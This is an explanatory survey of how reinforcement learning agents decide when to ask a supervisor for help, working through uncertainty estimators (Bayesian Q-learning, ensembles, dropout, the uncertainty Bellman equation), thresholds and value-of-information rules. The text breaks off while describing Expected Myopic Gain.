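# When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Should Ask for Help: Uncertainty Thresholds, Over-Asking and Under-Asking

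## When an agent should hand a decision to a person

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from rewards and penalties rather than from a list of correct moves. It tries actions, observes what follows and adjusts. Early in training most of its choices are poor, and in some settings a single poor choice can wreck a machine or hurt someone. One remedy is to let the agent hand a decision to a supervisor whenever its estimates are too uncertain.

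This helps only if the requests come at the right moments. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) study robots that explore tunnels under a remote operator. They say that too many requests add to the operator's workload and make the operator less responsive to alerts, while a late request can lead to a failure from which the robot does not recover. The supervisors in their study were people, but in most experiments on the subject the supervisor is a second program, usually an agent that has already mastered the task. This difference matters wherever a result concerns human time or judgement.

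### States, actions and action values

One example is the simulated robot in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), which crosses a grid of squares with holes in it. The robot's position is the *state*, and in every state it has four *actions*: up, down, left and right. Reaching the goal earns a *reward* of +1, falling into a hole earns −1, and either event ends the attempt, or *episode*. When the robot is directly beside a hole, it has a 25% chance of falling in, whichever way it tries to move. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and the aim of learning is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

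The *action value*, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor, which Da Silva and colleagues set at 0.9 for this floor.

Suppose the goal is two moves away and the square in between borders a hole. From that square, the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.75 and falls with probability 0.25, so continuing is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. One step earlier, the short route is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A four-move detour that stays clear of every hole is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the better policy takes the detour.

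The robot starts without these numbers and has to estimate them. Q-learning, the classic method, does this by moving Q(s, a) a little at a time towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. A table can hold the estimates for a small floor, but larger problems use a neural network to compute them.

### Two sources of uncertainty

An estimate of 0.5 may rest on four crossings or on four hundred, and the number alone does not reveal which. A Bayesian treatment therefore keeps the whole range of plausible values. It starts from a prior distribution over what Q(s, a) might be and updates it with each observation. The result, the *posterior*, gives every candidate value a probability in light of the data so far. Its variance measures how widely the candidates spread around their mean:

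Var[Q(s, a) | data] = E[(Q(s, a) − mean)² | data]

Suppose the robot is again on the square beside the hole, and it starts by treating every probability of falling as equally likely. After four attempts and one fall, the posterior for the value of going on has a mean of 0.33 and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.36. After 400 attempts and 100 falls, the mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.04. The next attempt will still end in either +1 or −1, and the standard deviation of those outcomes is about 0.87, which a thousand more attempts would not change.

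*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it, unlike *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. Da Silva and colleagues base requests for help on epistemic uncertainty. They reason that when it is low, the agent's value estimate is close to its final level, so advice would do more good elsewhere. They note that this holds only if the uncertainty estimate is accurate.

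### Exploration and irreversible mistakes

An agent has to try actions to reduce its epistemic uncertainty. A common method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Torrey and Taylor (2013) set ε at 0.05, or one step in twenty, in *Teaching on a Budget*. In a simulator that resets after every fall, exploration uses mainly computing time. A physical robot might need a hundred falls to learn how dangerous one square is, and those falls can damage it. García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that most exploration methods don't account for risk. An agent exploring at random spends much of its time in irrelevant parts of the problem and can enter states that damage it or its surroundings.

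Smarter exploration cannot always prevent irreversible mistakes. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. In one world, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action b once moves the agent to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second world, the actions are swapped. An agent with no prior information about which world it is in has to try one of the actions first, and in one of the two worlds that choice leaves it earning 0 forever.

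Kosoy calls the state with no way back a *trap*, and measures the damage as *regret*, the gap between what the agent achieves and what a reference policy would, here the best possible one. After a fatal first step, the gap widens by 1 at each further step. Many theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this difficulty by assuming that the world contains no traps or that it resets after each episode. Neither assumption suits surgery or spacecraft control. The agent lacks information it cannot safely gather, and a person who can already do the task often has that information.

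### The threshold rule and its four outcomes

The basic rule for requests is short. In each state s the agent computes an uncertainty estimate u(s) and compares it with a threshold τ:

- if u(s) > τ, it asks the supervisor and carries out the answer;
- otherwise, it follows its own policy.

RCMP, the algorithm of Da Silva and colleagues, computes u(s) as the variance among several value estimates, averaged over the available actions. Its threshold on the grid was 0.11. That number does not apply to other set-ups, because it depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the agent computes u(s). The right threshold depends on how burdensome a request is and how harmful a mistake would be.

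How well the rule works depends on individual decisions. A request is *needed* if, without it, the agent would make a mistake serious enough to justify the supervisor's time. Each decision has four possible outcomes, depending on whether a request was needed and whether the agent made one.

| | Request needed | Request not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | The supervisor redirects a robot that was about to pass beside the hole | Over-asking: the supervisor confirms a move the robot would have made anyway |
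| Agent acts alone | Under-asking: the robot takes the short route and risks the fall | The robot crosses open floor unaided |

*Over-asking* means making requests whose answers are not worth the supervisor's time. *Under-asking* means acting alone when a request would have prevented a serious mistake. Raising the threshold reduces over-asking but tends to increase under-asking. To reduce both, the agent needs a better u(s) that is high in states where the agent is about to go wrong and low elsewhere.

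Under-asking is also much harder to notice than over-asking. A supervisor who sees the robot's intended move can tell immediately that a request was pointless. When the robot fails to ask but should have, the supervisor has no such evidence until something breaks, which happens only one time in four beside the hole.

An agent's uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether it should ask for help. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier findings that human intervention was sometimes unnecessary or even harmful, so a robot can be in real difficulty and still gain nothing by asking. When one person oversees several agents, requests also compete for that person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) note in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* that an agent that asks a question it could have answered by searching past records may delay another agent's question that only the person can answer.

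An agent's uncertainty estimates are *well calibrated* when they match its actual errors, so that its 90% intervals for the action values contain the true values 90% of the time. The agent under-asks when its intervals are too narrow, because u(s) stays below the threshold, and over-asks when they are too wide.

An agent that is well calibrated in training may not remain so in use. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examines agents under *distribution shift*, where the situations in use differ from those in training. An agent can then pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

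### Terms

The literature has several names for most of these ideas. The supervisor, for instance, appears as a mentor, teacher, expert, demonstrator or advisor.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Action value (Q-value) | Total future reward an agent expects after a given action in a given state |
| Posterior variance | Spread of the plausible values of an action, given the data so far |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Uncertainty from lack of knowledge; more data can reduce it |
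| Aleatoric uncertainty | Uncertainty from randomness in the environment; more data cannot reduce it |
| Ensemble | Several value estimates, trained side by side, whose disagreement stands in for posterior variance |
| Head | One of several value estimates that share a single network |
| Request | The agent's act of handing a decision to the supervisor |
| Supervisor | Whoever answers a request, whether a person or a program |
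| Threshold | Level of estimated uncertainty above which the agent makes a request |
| Request rate | Share of steps on which the agent asks |
| Over-asking | Making requests whose answers are not worth the supervisor's time |
| Under-asking | Acting alone where a request would have prevented a costly mistake |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated and actual uncertainty |
| Distribution shift | Difference between the situations in training and those in use |
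| Regret | Gap between the agent's results and those of a reference policy, normally the best possible one, though the supervisor's policy can also serve as the reference |

### From "ask for help" to requests by the learner

García and Fernández trace the idea of a program that learns from outside advice to John McCarthy in 1959. The "ask for help" setting comes from Jeffery Clouse's work in the 1990s, including his 1996 dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. When the learner asks for help, the supervisor replies with the action it would take in that state. The learner performs the action and updates its policy from the reward, as if it had chosen the action itself.

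Clouse timed the requests in two ways. In one, the agent asked for help at a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly through training. In the other, it asked when the highest and lowest action values in a state were close together, on the theory that an agent with no clear favourite is unsure what to do.

García and Fernández explain why a small gap between action values is a poor sign of uncertainty in a maze. The squares connect so well that the true action values are nearly equal almost everywhere, so even an agent that had learned them perfectly would keep asking for help. A small gap can mean either that the agent has too little data to rank the actions or that the choice hardly matters. Posterior variance distinguishes the two cases.

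Torrey and Taylor used the same quantity, the highest action value minus the lowest, but interpreted it in the opposite way. In their experiments, a trained agent, the teacher, watched a learning agent play and decided when to advise it. The teacher computed the gap from its own final action values. A large gap marked a state as important, since a wrong move there would lose a lot of reward. The teacher could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, about half the steps of one well-played game, and 100 in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill.

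In Pac-Man, when teacher and student used the same learning method and the same description of the game, saving advice for important states worked slightly but consistently better than using it all at the start. Saving it for important states where the student was about to make a mistake worked better still, but required the student to announce each move in advance. Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because they hoped to teach human students one day, and people have limited patience for being corrected. They set no penalty for using the teacher's attention.

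Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) argued in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that constantly monitoring an agent is mentally demanding for people, who may stop paying attention. They compared teacher-led and learner-led methods in Pac-Man, using a program as the teacher, and counted the states it had to examine. The best teacher-led method required 72,382 states, while the most demanding learner-led method required 6,359.

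Students taught by the teacher-led method also scored higher, averaging 3,056 points after 200 training games, against 2,688 for the next best method. A combined scheme, in which the learner called for attention and the teacher then decided whether to advise, kept the higher scores but lowered the count only to 64,711.

The combined schemes produced both kinds of error. Learners that called the teacher when their own value gap was large often called unnecessarily, because their action values were still inaccurate. Learners that followed Clouse's rule and called when the gap was small missed most of the states where advice mattered. Amir and colleagues add that some mistakes in Pac-Man are especially harmful, and that rules based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity are likely to do better where an agent can easily reverse its mistakes.

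When the learner decides when to ask for help, the supervisor doesn't have to watch it, but the timing depends on the learner's own estimates, and the learner has the least experience of the task. Much of the later work tries to improve that timing. Da Silva and colleagues replaced the value gap with disagreement among several estimates. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) bases requests on how unfamiliar a state is, and *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the learner a third option, reusing advice it has already received. In *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent weighs a penalty for each query against acting alone.

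## Estimating the variance of action values

The threshold rule needs a number u(s), and the posterior variance of the action values is the obvious candidate. An agent can compute this variance exactly only in small problems. In larger ones it must approximate it, and the approximations differ in what they measure and how much computation they need. Researchers developed most of them for exploration, where high variance is a reason to try an action rather than to ask for help.

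### Exact updating in small problems

In *Bayesian Q-learning*, Dearden, Friedman and Russell (1998) replaced each entry in the Q-learning table with a probability distribution. They assumed that the *return*, the total discounted reward that follows an action, has a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which is the action value, and an unknown variance. The agent's belief about these two unknowns is a normal-gamma distribution, described by four numbers for each state and action: a best guess μ₀ at the mean, the number λ of observations that guess is worth, and α and β, which describe the spread of the returns.

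When n returns with average M arrive, λ grows by n, α grows by n/2, and the best guess moves to (λμ₀ + nM)/(λ + n). β grows with the spread of the new returns and their distance from the old guess. The posterior variance of the action value is then

Var[Q(s, a) | data] = β / (λ(α − 1))

Here β/(α − 1) is the agent's estimate of the aleatoric variance of the returns. Dividing it by λ gives the epistemic variance of their mean.

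For the robot beside the hole, the starting values are μ₀ = 0, λ = 1, α = 2 and β = 1. After four attempts and one fall, the estimated variance of the returns is 0.87 and the variance of the action value is 0.87/5, or 0.17. After 400 attempts and 100 falls, the variance of the returns is 0.75 and that of the action value is 0.0019. The normal distribution fits poorly here because the only possible returns are +1 and −1. Dearden and colleagues justify it for tasks in which a return is the sum of many random rewards.

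A more serious difficulty is that the formula requires complete returns, while Q-learning updates after every move, when the agent has seen only one reward and the next state. The agent has to estimate the rest of the return from its beliefs about the next state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares two ways to do this. Moment matching has a simple formula but can make the agent overconfident, because it treats a guess about the rest of the episode much like an observation. Mixture updating averages over the possible returns and is more cautious, but it requires numerical integration at each update.

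Dearden and colleagues also treated the beliefs about different states and actions as independent. They conceded that this is probably false, since the value of one square depends on the values of its neighbours. Guo, Ho and Singh (2025), in *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process*, argue that assumptions like these leave it doubtful whether an agent gets the full benefit of Bayesian uncertainty. They build the posterior directly from the Bellman optimality equations, under which the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the expected value of the best action in the next state. (Their problems have no discounting.)

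Each move the agent observes adds one such equation. If a robot has moved from square 1 to square 2 and received no reward, the value of that move equals the best value available in square 2, but both numbers are still unknown. Infinitely many value tables fit such partial data, and only the prior makes some more plausible than others.

Guo and colleagues represent this posterior with a population of candidate value tables that they adjust as data arrive, a method called sequential Monte Carlo. When rewards are deterministic, a candidate either satisfies an equation or doesn't, so the sampler can't tell which of the failing candidates are closer to satisfying it. They therefore add artificial noise to the equations and reduce it gradually. Without further shortcuts, the computation grows with the square of time, because the sampler keeps re-evaluating a growing body of data. This is feasible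 on a small grid but not in a video game whose states are images.

### Ensembles and heads

Exact updating is intractable in large problems, so *UCB Exploration via Q-Ensembles* (2017) trains several value estimates and treats them as samples from the posterior. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, describe the usual method, *bootstrapping*, in which each estimate starts from its own random weights and trains on its own random subset of the agent's experience. The estimates converge where data are plentiful and keep some of their initial differences elsewhere. With enough data, each estimate averages over the random outcomes of an action, so the remaining disagreement is mainly epistemic.

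An ensemble of complete networks multiplies memory and training time by the number of members. Da Silva and colleagues reduced that cost in RCMP by giving one network several heads, so that only the last layer multiplies. For each training example, a random mask selects the heads that learn from it. The agent acts on the average of the heads, and its uncertainty estimate is

u(s) = (1/|A|) Σₐ Var[Q₁(s, a), …, Q_h(s, a)]

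where |A| is the number of actions and h is the number of heads. Suppose there are five heads and two actions:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Head 5 | Mean | Variance (÷5) | Variance (÷4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Action B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Average of the two actions | | | | | | | 0.084 | 0.105 |

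Variance has two standard formulas. One divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, n, and the other divides by n − 1 to correct for estimating the mean from the same values. With a threshold of 0.1, which Da Silva and colleagues used for the video game Pong, the agent acts alone under the first formula and asks for help under the second. Their published equation contains only "var" and doesn't specify the divisor. Software defaults also differ, with NumPy dividing by n and PyTorch by n − 1. The choice changes the result by a factor of 1.25 with five heads and by a factor of 2 with two, so a published threshold is hard to reuse without knowing the divisor.

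Averaging over actions can lower u(s) without reducing the disagreement about any one action. Nearly all the disagreement in the table concerns action B. If the agent had two more actions on which all heads agreed, u(s) would fall by half, to 0.042 or 0.053, and the agent would act alone under either formula. But the heads would disagree about A and B as much as before, and heads 3 and 5 would still rank B above A.

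Using more heads makes the estimate steadier but takes more computation. On the grid, Da Silva and colleagues found that the estimate generally fell during training, but with only two heads it could jump suddenly when the robot met a new situation.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was originally a way to stop neural networks from memorising their training data. It switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout on after training, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time, and uses the spread of those outputs to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Unlike an ensemble, it needs only one network.

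*Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses dropout to decide when the agent should request advice. Dropout makes an agent's value estimates noisier, and learning from rewards is already noisy, so the method applies dropout only to a second network, trained alongside the agent's own on the same data and target values. The second network's dropout layer has a fifth of its units switched off at random. For each state, the method runs this network 100 times, computes the variance of the 100 values for each action, and averages the variances over the actions, as RCMP does.

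The second network doesn't constrain how the agent is built, and the designer can switch it off when the agent no longer needs advice. However, it has to be trained, and each decision requires 100 passes through it. A higher dropout rate also generally makes the outputs vary more even if the data are the same, so a threshold chosen for one rate may not suit another.

### Variance networks

A variance network has two outputs for each action, a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises

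(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

where y is the target value. The first term makes it costly to predict a small variance and then miss the target by a lot, and the second makes it costly to predict a large variance everywhere. For the robot beside the hole, y is +1 three times in four and −1 otherwise, and the best prediction is μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.75.

This σ² estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and in a state the robot has never visited, its value is only the network's extrapolation. The method needs little computation, since it adds one output per action and takes a single pass per decision. But the first term of the loss divides errors by σ², so the network learns the mean slowly where outcomes are noisy. Some versions add an ordinary squared error to the loss to offset this.

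During learning, σ² also includes some variation that doesn't come from the environment. The targets y include the agent's own value estimates for the next state, which change as it learns, so σ² can be large early in training even in a fully predictable task.

### Epistemic neural networks and fixed random priors

An ensemble of five networks gives five samples from an approximate posterior, and more samples require more members. An epistemic neural network avoids this by taking a second input, a random *index* ξ. Each value of ξ selects one plausible set of action values, so the agent can get any number of samples from one network by drawing new indices.

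Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Star Meets Scalable Posterior Sampling*, built an agent called HyperAgent on a closely related design, the hypermodel. Its value function is the sum of two parts:

f(s, a, ξ) = learned part(s, a, ξ) + fixed prior(s, a, ξ)

The prior is a network with random weights that training never changes. The learned part starts near zero, so at first the prior alone determines how much the values vary with ξ. Training then adjusts the learned part until the sum of the two fits the data. This largely cancels the prior's variation in states the agent has visited often, but cancels little of it in states unlike any the agent has visited, so the variance there stays high.

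HyperAgent also stores a random vector with each observed transition and uses it to shift the training target slightly, by an amount that depends on ξ. The model therefore fits a slightly different version of the data for each index, which has much the same effect as the random subsets in a bootstrapped ensemble. Li and colleagues show that an ensemble is a special case of a hypermodel, in which the index has only as many possible values as the ensemble has members.

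Only the last layer of HyperAgent depends on the index ξ, and that dependence is linear. If ξ comes from a standard normal distribution, the variance of each action value is a sum of squared coefficients, which the agent could compute without sampling. This takes about as much extra storage as adding heads. On 26 Atari video games, HyperAgent reached human-level scores after 1.5 million interactions. With the same amount of data, an ensemble method with fixed priors and twice as many parameters reached 0.22 of that level. These results concern exploration, and Li and colleagues did not test whether the variance identifies the states in which an agent should ask for help.

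### Carrying uncertainty back from later steps

An action value depends on everything that happens until the end of the episode, so uncertainty about a late step makes all the earlier values uncertain too. A robot may have walked down a corridor hundreds of times without ever opening the door at the end. It knows where each step leads, but it can't know what the step is worth without knowing what is behind the door. An uncertainty measure based on how often the robot has made each move would still be low all the way to the door.

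Ensembles can carry this uncertainty back to earlier states if each head learns from its own estimate of the next state's value, as the heads in RCMP do. Heads that disagree about the last square then also disagree about the squares leading to it. If all heads learned from one shared target, they would converge on the same values in the corridor. The dropout network in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse* also loses this uncertainty, because its targets come from the agent's single main network and contain no information about how uncertain the later values are.

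The *uncertainty Bellman equation* does the carrying explicitly:

U(s, a) = γ²u(s, a) + γ² E[U(s′, a′)]

U(s, a) is the variance of the action value, u(s, a) is the *local* uncertainty that comes from the current transition alone, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation is taken over the next state s′ and the next action a′ under the agent's policy. The discount factor is squared because scaling a quantity by γ scales its variance by γ².

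Suppose a robot walks along a fixed route towards a single uncertain transition with u = 0.2. Everything else on the route is certain, γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.1. At the transition, U is 0.81 × 0.2 = 0.162. It is 0.131 one step before, 0.106 two steps before and 0.086 three steps before. The robot therefore first asks for help two steps before the transition. If it used only local uncertainty, it would not ask until it reached the transition, by which time it might have passed the start of a safe detour.

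The result also depends on what the robot is likely to do next. If the step just before the transition leads to it only half the time, and otherwise to a part of the route that is certain, U at that step falls to 0.066, so the robot doesn't ask until it reaches the transition.

### From an upper bound to an exact variance

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) derived the first version of the equation, for episodes of limited length without discounting. Its local uncertainty is the variance of the estimated reward plus a term for the uncertain transition probabilities, which contains the square of the largest value any action could have. This term makes the estimate crude but ensures that the solution is never below the true posterior variance. An agent that compared this upper bound with its threshold would tend to over-ask.

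The uncertainty Bellman equation adds variances, while many earlier exploration methods added standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The first leads to one uncertain reward, and the second leads through a chain of H states with smaller uncertain rewards whose total is as uncertain as the single reward. After n tries of each action, both values have variance σ²/n, which is what the equation gives. Adding standard deviations along the chain gives a standard deviation of σ√(H/n) instead of the correct σ/√n. This is too large by a factor of √H, or about 3.2 for a chain of ten states. An agent that used these sums to decide when to ask for help would treat long routes as more uncertain than short ones merely because they are long.

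In a simulated chain of ten states, the agent that added standard deviations took much longer to discover that the first action was better. O'Donoghue and colleagues then used a neural network to approximate the solution in Atari games. Exploring with this approximation improved on ε-greedy exploration in 51 of 57 games.

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, closed the gap between the bound and the true variance. The form of the equation stays the same, and only the local uncertainty changes. The agent keeps a posterior over the possible transition probabilities p, and the local uncertainty becomes

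u(s, a) = Var[Q̄(s′, a′)] − E_p[Var_p[Q_p(s′, a′)]]

The first term is the total variance of the next action value, computed with the posterior average of the transition probabilities and the average values Q̄. The second term is the variance that chance alone would cause in the next value if a given p were true, averaged over the plausible values of p. Subtracting the second term removes the aleatoric part.

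Luis and colleagues show the effect in a small example, which they also give in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023). The chance of moving from the start to a second state is either 0.7 or 0.6, and the chance of success at the second state is either 0.5 or 0.4, with each possibility equally likely. Their figures follow if success gives a reward of 100, all other rewards are zero and there is no discounting. The value at the second state is then either 50 or 40, with a variance of 25.

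A tighter bound than O'Donoghue's, which Luis and colleagues credit to Zhou and colleagues, gives a variance of 21.3 at the start: 5.1 from not knowing the first chance, plus 0.65 × 25 = 16.2 from the second state. This is about 36% above the true variance of 15.7, because the bound multiplies the second state's variance by 0.65. The starting value is the first chance times the value of the second state, so that variance should be multiplied by roughly 0.65² instead. The exact equation also passes back 16.2, but it corrects the total by using a local uncertainty of −0.6 at the start in place of 5.1. This local uncertainty can be negative because it is only a correction term, and the total is still a valid variance.

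The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that what the agent learns about the transitions from one state and action carries no information about the transitions from any other. This is natural when the model is a table but fails for a neural network, which generalises from one state to others. The second is that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode, which is easy to ensure in episodes of limited length by making the step number part of the state. The rewards must also be known, although Luis and colleagues extend the equation to unknown rewards by adding the rewards' posterior variance. This requires two further independence assumptions. Finally, the equation gives the variance of a fixed policy's values, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy.

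When the assumptions fail, the equation can produce a negative variance. Luis and colleagues therefore replace negative local uncertainties with zero, which still gives a tighter bound than Zhou's. They tested this version in seven connected rooms where the agent could return to the same squares, which violated the second assumption. It had lower regret than every other method they tried, including one that used the plain variance of an ensemble. They attribute the ensemble method's higher regret to its larger variance estimates, which took more episodes to shrink.

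For tasks with continuous states, Luis and colleagues had to approximate further. The theoretically correct local uncertainties were tiny, often around 0.001, and a network had trouble learning from them. So they used the variance of an ensemble of value estimates instead, and trained a separate network to solve the equation.

This works for exploration, but it no longer gives the exact variance. An ensemble's variance already includes uncertainty from later steps, and the equation then adds that uncertainty again at each step. In the earlier example with u = 0.2, the true variance three steps before the uncertain transition is 0.086, but the equation would give 0.279 even with a perfect ensemble. With a threshold of 0.1, the robot would start asking fourteen steps before the transition instead of two. Anyone who used this estimate to decide when the robot should ask would need to choose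 a new threshold.

### Splitting total variance into two parts

Agents can also learn the whole distribution of returns. A common method, quantile regression, estimates the returns at evenly spaced quantiles. A single network trained this way captures aleatoric uncertainty, because with enough data the spread of its estimates approaches the spread of the returns. An ensemble also captures epistemic uncertainty, through the differences between its networks' estimates.

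Write θ_τ(ψ) for the return that ensemble member ψ predicts at quantile τ. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues give the split, which they take from earlier work by Clements and colleagues:

Var over τ and ψ of θ = E_τ[Var_ψ(θ)] + Var_τ[E_ψ(θ)]

The first part is epistemic and measures how much the members disagree at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. The second part is aleatoric and measures the spread of the distribution obtained by averaging the members.

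Suppose two members predict the return beside the hole at four quantiles. One has learned that the robot falls a quarter of the time, and the other that it falls half the time.

| | Worst quarter | Second | Third | Best quarter | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Member 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the members | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.6875 |
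| Variance between members | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | |

The epistemic part is 0.25 and the aleatoric part is 0.6875. They add up to 0.9375, which is the variance of all eight predictions taken together.

This epistemic part differs from the posterior variance of the action value. The two action values are the means, 0.5 and 0, and their variance is 0.0625. The same total also splits into this variance plus the average variance within each member, 0.875. Both splits are valid, but the one Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use counts disagreement about the shape of the distribution as well as its mean. Its epistemic part can never be smaller than the variance of the means, and here it is four times as large. With a threshold of 0.1, an agent would ask for help under their split and act alone under the other.

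Neither split can reveal an error that all ensemble members share. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore add a term for the distance between the ensemble's predictions and the training target. They use it to choose which past experiences the agent should replay, for which the target is already available. An agent deciding whether to ask for help can't compute the term in time, because the target depends on the reward and the next state, which it sees only after acting.

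Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, combined heads and quantiles to time a driving agent's requests for advice. They trained the agent in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights. Its network outputs a return for every combination of head, quantile and action. They tried two measures of epistemic uncertainty, both averaged over the actions. One is the average gap between the quantiles of each pair of heads, which would be 0.5 for the two members in the table. The other averages each head's worst returns and takes the variance of those averages across heads. If "worst" means the lower half, the averages in the table are 0 and −1, and the variance is 0.25.

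Their aleatoric measure also uses only the worst returns. They average the quantiles over the heads, then take the variance of the lower ones. They compute it only for the action the car is about to take, because the danger at a blocked-view intersection depends on whether the car waits or pulls out.

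## Which uncertainty should trigger a request, and at what cost

The estimators described so far measure the spread of plausible action values. That spread matters only if an answer could change what the agent does.

### What an answer is worth

In the five-head example, an agent acting alone picks action A, with a mean value of 1.0, over action B, with a mean of 0.8. Suppose a supervisor knows the true values and will name the better action, and each head is equally likely to be right. If head 1, 2 or 4 is right, the supervisor names A and nothing changes. If head 3 is right, the supervisor names B, which is worth 1.4 where A would have brought 1.1. If head 5 is right, B brings 1.0 where A would have brought 0.9. An agent that asks therefore expects the average of each head's highest value:

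(0.9 + 1.0 + 1.4 + 1.1 + 1.0) / 5 = 1.08

The difference of 0.08 is the *value of information*, the improvement an agent can expect from learning something before it decides. Asking pays only if it costs less than 0.08, measured in the same units as the reward. In general, with the averages taken over the plausible action values,

value of asking = E[maxₐ Q(s, a)] − maxₐ E[Q(s, a)]

Adding the same number to B in every head leaves the variance as it was but changes the value of asking:

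| Change to B in every head | Mean of B | Average variance (÷4) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.0 | 0.105 | 0.16 |
| None | 0.8 | 0.105 | 0.08 |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.105 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −1.2 | 0.105 | 0 |

With a variance threshold of 0.1, the agent asks for help in all four cases. In the last case, every head ranks A far above B, so the supervisor can only confirm A.

Variance can mislead even when the actions are close in value. Suppose the heads' estimates for both actions range from 0 to 2, but each head's estimate for A is exactly 0.2 higher than its estimate for B. The variance is large, but the value of asking is zero. This happens whenever the uncertainty concerns something the agent will face whichever action it takes, like the unopened door at the end of the corridor. A robot that can only walk towards that door gains nothing by asking which way to walk, but the same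 variance would justify asking at a fork where one branch avoids the door.

The figure of 0.08 covers a single decision. An answer that also improves later decisions is worth more.

### From the reject option to a rule for requests

Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for classifiers, programs that assign labels to inputs. The classifier may decline to answer, which is called the *reject option*. The penalty is 0 for a correct label, 1 for a wrong one and c for declining. If the most probable label has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline when 1 − p is at least c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c may vary between inputs.

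The rule is optimal only if the classifier's probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. But many errors in the probabilities don't change the decision. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with two labels and c = 0.2, it is enough to know that p is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

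Chow's c is a flat fee for everything that follows a rejection. A supervisor who answers can also be wrong, so the full rule for requests has one more term:

ask if (expected loss from acting alone) > (cost of asking) + (expected loss under the supervisor's answer)

Research on *learning to defer*, in which a model either predicts or passes the case to an expert, uses the same comparison. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), consulting an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) shows that, when there is no fee, the model should defer if the expert is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

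The extra term can reverse a decision. A classifier that is 70% sure of its label has an expected loss of 0.3, so with c = 0.2 it should decline under Chow's rule. If the supervisor is wrong in 15% of such cases, asking has an expected loss of 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35, so the classifier should answer alone.

For an agent with action values, the loss is how far the chosen action's value falls below the best action's. In the five-head example, acting alone loses 0.08 on average, and following an infallible supervisor loses nothing. The better and worse actions differ in value by 0.36 on average across the heads. If the supervisor names the worse action 10% of the time, following the answer loses 0.036 on average, so asking reduces the expected loss by 0.044. If the supervisor's error rate is above 22%, the agent should not follow its answers, even if asking carries no penalty.

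Although none of these quantities is a variance, a variance threshold approximates the rule when the actions with uncertain values are nearly tied for best, choosing the wrong one has serious consequences, and the supervisor is reliable.

### Expected Myopic Gain

So far the agent could only ask which action to take now. In *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, Cohn, Maxim and colleagues let the agent also choose what to ask. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over possible worlds, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. It can ask where an action leads from some state, or what reward a state gives.

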